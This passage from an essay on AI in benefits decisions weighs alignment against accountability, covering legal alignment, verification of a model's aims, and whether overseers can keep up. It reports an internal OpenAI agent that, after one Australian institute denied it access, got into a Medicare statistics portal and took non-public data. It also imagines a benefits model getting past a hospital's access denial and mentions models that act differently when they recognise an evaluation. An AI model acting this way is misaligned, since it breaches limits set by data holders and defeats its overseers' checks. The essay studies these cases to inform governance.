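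| Misaligned but legible | Everyone with an old report on a condition that has not changed | Any of them, from the letter | The named official, or a court | The model applies a rule that nobody enacted | None, if claimants can challenge the rule |
| Misaligned and illegible | The same large group | Someone who compares many files | Nobody, until an official gets the power | The model applies a rule that nobody enacted | Nobody can identify the rule or answer for it |

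Both accounts take the statute as given, so they omit the serious harm that the statute itself can cause claimants, even at the first agency. If a model had faithfully applied the harsh Dutch rule on repaying childcare benefits, and the tax authority had clearly explained each demand, there would have been no fault under either account.

The second agency might have excellent test results, but some of the people it correctly refuses on the evidence in the file would have qualified if they had known which document was missing. The error rate doesn't count these refusals because they were correct. If a court quashes one of them for inadequate reasons, the agency can use the same model to write a longer letter. A tribunal that hears the claim afresh can do more, since it doesn't need the agency's reasons.

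The third agency gives claimants a good argument, but they still need someone with power to accept it. Robodebt recipients who won at a tribunal were in a similar position, since the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

The fourth agency would become like the second if it retrained its model, and like the third if it only improved its letters. The two accounts therefore describe different faults, and fixing one does not fix the other. The two repairs compete mainly for money and attention. Retraining would help more claimants at once, but someone has to find the model's fault first, and good records make that more likely.

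An agency can also be wrong about which of the four it resembles. Models' stated reasoning often omits what changed the answer, so an agency whose letters give acceptable reasons may look aligned and legible when it is neither.

### What good aims leave unsettled

A model's good aims do not show who authorised its use. Two agencies could use the same well-aligned model. The head of one approves its use under a statute that permits it, while a manager at the other installs a trial copy to clear a backlog. The agencies' decision letters might be identical, but a court could set aside the second agency's refusals because nobody with the necessary power had approved the model's use.

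A claimant whose claim is refused also needs someone to justify the decision and a way to overturn it, and a better model doesn't provide either. A more accurate version of Michigan's MiDAS system would have wrongly accused fewer people of fraud, but those it did wrongly accuse could have missed the appeal deadline just as easily.

Good aims can also go out of date. If a court changes how agencies must assess chronic pain, a model that followed the law before the ruling may break it afterward, and someone has to order the retraining. Gabriel and other alignment researchers who study who has the right to set a system's aims would probably agree. This omission matters when a vendor or an agency presents good test results as a complete answer to a claimant's complaint.

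### When an AI system acts outside any decision

The legibility account has a different gap. An agency can trace a refusal to a named official and still be wrong, as the third agency is, or it can record a reason that had nothing to do with the result. A tribunal may eventually find these faults because the claimant has a decision to appeal. But an AI agent, a program that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, can do harm without anyone making a decision.

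In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

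OpenAI identified the incident in August, while reviewing billions of past runs. It told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay at 84 days. The company emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

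Here there was no application, no official exercising a power and no letter with reasons. No identifiable person decided to open the files. OpenAI also had no clear duty to report what had happened. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome laws requiring it. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since apologised and promised an Australian task force. Neither step is accountability in Bovens's sense unless the company is obliged to explain itself.

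The alignment account fits the agent's behaviour better, because the agent pursued a harmless goal by means it should have given up when the first institute denied it access. But giving the agent better aims would not have determined who had to tell Australia, or how soon.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It plans to require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and to set up a regulator that can impose penalties. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government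 did not publish the review's findings, so the public cannot read what the review concluded had gone wrong.

The planned law would hold a company accountable for what its system does, whether or not anyone made a decision. That would cover cases like this one, but only after someone notices the incident, and the company may be the only one able to notice it. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to look for incidents.

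Similarly, suppose a benefits agency gives its model tools to collect missing medical records, and a hospital's system denies it access. If the model gets in anyway, the agency might grant the claim for good reasons, based on genuine documents. Someone who reviewed only the decision would find nothing wrong. To find the intrusion, the agency would need a log of everything the model did and someone with the time to examine it.

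### Training AI systems to follow the law

One group of proposals would address both gaps by using law as the standard for how AI systems behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies now write most of the specifications for their models, often with little public input. In a democracy, by contrast, legislatures are supposed to make law through an open process that citizens can hold to account. When a model follows a benefits statute, its goal was set by a body with the right to set it. This partly answers critics who ask whose values an "aligned" system follows.

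Kolt and colleagues describe three paths for research. One aligns AI systems with legal rules, so that a system obeys the rules that would bind a person in its position, even if those rules don't apply to machines. For example, an agent that advertises a product would not make fraudulent claims. Under this approach, OpenAI's agent should have respected the access limits that would bind a human researcher.

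Its designers would also have had to choose which country's law it should follow. Kolt and colleagues list options including the law of the place where the system operates, where its developer is based, or where the people it affects live. In the Medicare incident, the developer was American and the portal was Australian.

Another approach is to adapt the methods lawyers use to interpret rules. Suppose the benefits statute requires "recent" medical evidence without defining the word. A model could compare the claim with earlier tribunal decisions, apply standard rules for reading statutes, or identify why the legislature wanted recent evidence. If the aim was to detect changes in a claimant's health, a fourteen-month-old report on a condition that never improves may be recent enough. These methods can produce different answers, so someone has to choose between them. Kolt and colleagues deliberately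 leave disputes between legal theories open, and doubt that current systems can handle the moral reasoning some of the methods require.

The remaining path uses legal concepts to structure relationships of trust and cooperation between AI systems and people. Boeglin (2026) develops this idea in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. He thinks law can be a "coach" for AI as well as the umpire most legal writers describe, which penalises badly aligned systems. Models can learn from statutes and court decisions, which contain centuries of answers to the problem of acting on someone else's behalf.

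Boeglin divides alignment into four problems, which he calls control, orientation, divination and ethics. Control means keeping a system within its authority while leaving it enough freedom to be useful. Orientation is about whom the system serves, divination is about working out what that person wants, and ethics is about the limits on how the system may get it. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when the Indianapolis 500 race has pushed up prices. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, ChatGPT would have to put the user's interests ahead of a higher commission for OpenAI.

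Boeglin's approach also helps with the official who types "draft a refusal". She has no legal power to refuse a valid claim, so a model trained on the relevant law should tell her if the evidence doesn't support a refusal.

Boeglin expects critics to object that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and written for humans. Robodebt, which went ahead despite legal advice against income averaging, suggests a further difficulty, because designers could have described a model as following the law even if it followed the department's instructions rather than the statute. That model would have averaged incomes, whereas one that followed the statute might have refused.

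Even a model's perfect obedience to the law would not make anyone answerable for its output. A retired judge could read a claimant's file at home, apply the statute correctly and conclude that she does not qualify. Her claim would remain undecided because the judge has no power to decide it, and the judge would owe her no explanation. A legally aligned model is in the same position. It could follow the rules on authority and withhold a refusal until the right official had adopted it. This would protect the official's role, but an institution would still have to appoint the official and make her answer for the refusal.

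Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and say it is no substitute for regulating the people and organisations that build and use AI. They also mention that the law could be changed to impose duties on AI systems themselves, which might require treating them as legal actors, somewhat like corporations. But a corporation can be held accountable because it has assets to lose and directors whom a court can summon. Without something similar, an AI system would be accountable only in name, and the claimant would still have to look for the people behind it.

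### If people could verify a system's aims

Legal alignment adds a duty for AI systems, while Caputo raises the possibility of removing some duties from agencies. Law requires records and reasons partly because officials care about their careers, politics and convenience as well as the statute, and nobody can inspect their motives. If engineers could verify that a model pursued the statute's objectives and relied only on legally relevant considerations, agencies would have less need of procedures meant to detect officials with other goals.

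The verification would rely partly on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Other AI systems could also check every decision, whereas people can usually check only a sample. Caputo presents this as speculative. He acknowledges that current alignment methods have serious problems, that engineers could align a system to the wrong objective, and that procedures have other purposes, such as giving people a chance to participate.

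In the benefit case, verification might mean the caseworker no longer has to write a note proving that she considered the specialist's report. Pasquale would object, because he thinks the claimant is owed a person's consideration as well as the right result. On either view, the claimant should keep her hearing, because she may know things that the file omits and that no inspection of the model would reveal, such as the fourteen-month waiting list.

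Removing records at the same time would be risky. Suppose the agency stops keeping a detailed file on each decision because auditors have verified the model, and a researcher later discovers that the auditors missed the one-year rule. Caputo points out that setting aside every decision by a faulty system could affect millions of people, many of them unaffected by the fault, and overwhelm the agency. A court can order a narrower remedy only if someone can identify the affected claims. So even if verification justifies less review before a refusal goes out, the agency should keep the records it would need to correct mistakes.

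### Whether overseers can keep up

Verification also requires people who can judge whether it has succeeded. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. If their minds are comparable, citizens can follow the reasons for a decision, notice an abuse of power and judge whether to remove the people responsible.

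Rost tests the assumption on an imagined superintelligent AI system with limited powers of government. He sets six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (people can correct the system or shut it down), non-domination (nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in others' lives), subsidiarity (authority stays at the lowest level that works) and resilience under stress. He finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might address the failures in subsidiarity and resilience, but he thinks those in legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. The checks also fail together, because each depends on someone being able to evaluate the system.

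A future model might be better than any doctor at predicting who can work, but on grounds that no doctor can follow. A tribunal could not tell whether the model's reasons were good. An auditor might mistake a discovery for an error, or the reverse, and the official with the power to switch the model off would not know when to do so. The agency could still follow people whom the model found fit for work and see whether they kept a job. That would test the model's overall record but would not explain any single refusal. Rost considers a similar argument from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people can accept an authority if following it serves them well. Rost replies that they must still be able to assess the authority's performance independently.

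Today's benefits model poses a much smaller problem, because an adjudicator with enough time can read the file and decide whether the refusal was right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes a similar point about sentencing tools such as COMPAS. Anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS if they had access to its method, so disclosure would restore much of the missing oversight. At the other extreme, some models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, and the paper argues that even full access to their internals would not solve the problem.

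That paper rates six governance arrangements, from sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. But Rost did all the ratings himself. The most capable systems in his sample are also subject to some of the weakest rules, so, as he acknowledges, he cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of poor institutional design. He offers his findings as hypotheses.

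Courts and legislatures already oversee agencies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests borrowing their methods, which include limited mandates, stated reasons, a full record and sometimes a final decision by an accountable human. These methods have not always worked. Caputo's later article quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during deliberations over a technical air-pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A tribunal that could not follow a model's reasoning might defer to the model in the same way.

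*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, disputes that more capable AI must escape human control. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects depend on how organisations choose to use it. They can audit a system, monitor it, restrict its access to what the task requires, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when something goes wrong. The essay therefore looks for the main defence against misalignment in the setting where a system is used. It predicts that controlling AI will become a larger part of people's jobs.

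The essay also predicts that organisations will adopt AI slowly for high-stakes decisions. It describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests included information that would come too late to help in practice. A benefits model could do well in tests for a similar reason if the closed claims used for testing still contained notes that staff wrote after the decision.

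Slow adoption would give institutions time to discover such mistakes, but institutions do not always adopt AI slowly, as DOGE showed when it used ChatGPT to end grants. The court's ruling against DOGE fits the essay's view that institutions can keep control, but the grant holders had already lost their funding by then.

The Medicare incident can support either side. The agent got past access restrictions that the essay counts among the main defences, but people could improve those restrictions without solving the alignment problem. The essay also explicitly rejects the idea of superintelligence that Rost starts from, so the disagreement is largely about whether such systems will exist. A benefits agency doesn't need to settle that question, because its oversight can fail even when its officials understand every file.

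Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains that producing another AI output costs very little, but a disputed decision still needs someone's attention. At the American health insurer Cigna, company doctors reportedly used a claim-review system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were capable of understanding a medical claim, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to review one. The post suggests asking which parts of an institution's oversight would grow if its use of AI increased a hundredfold. An agency that processes many more claims with the same caseworkers and tribunal has weakened its oversight, however well aligned its model is.

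Some of the essay's controls would reduce the harm when review falls behind. The agency could automatically stop sending refusals if tribunals overturned an unusual number of them. It could also make provisional payments to claimants who appeal, so that those wrongly refused can still pay their rent while they wait. These payments would cost the agency money when an appeal fails, but they would also give it a reason to resolve appeals quickly.
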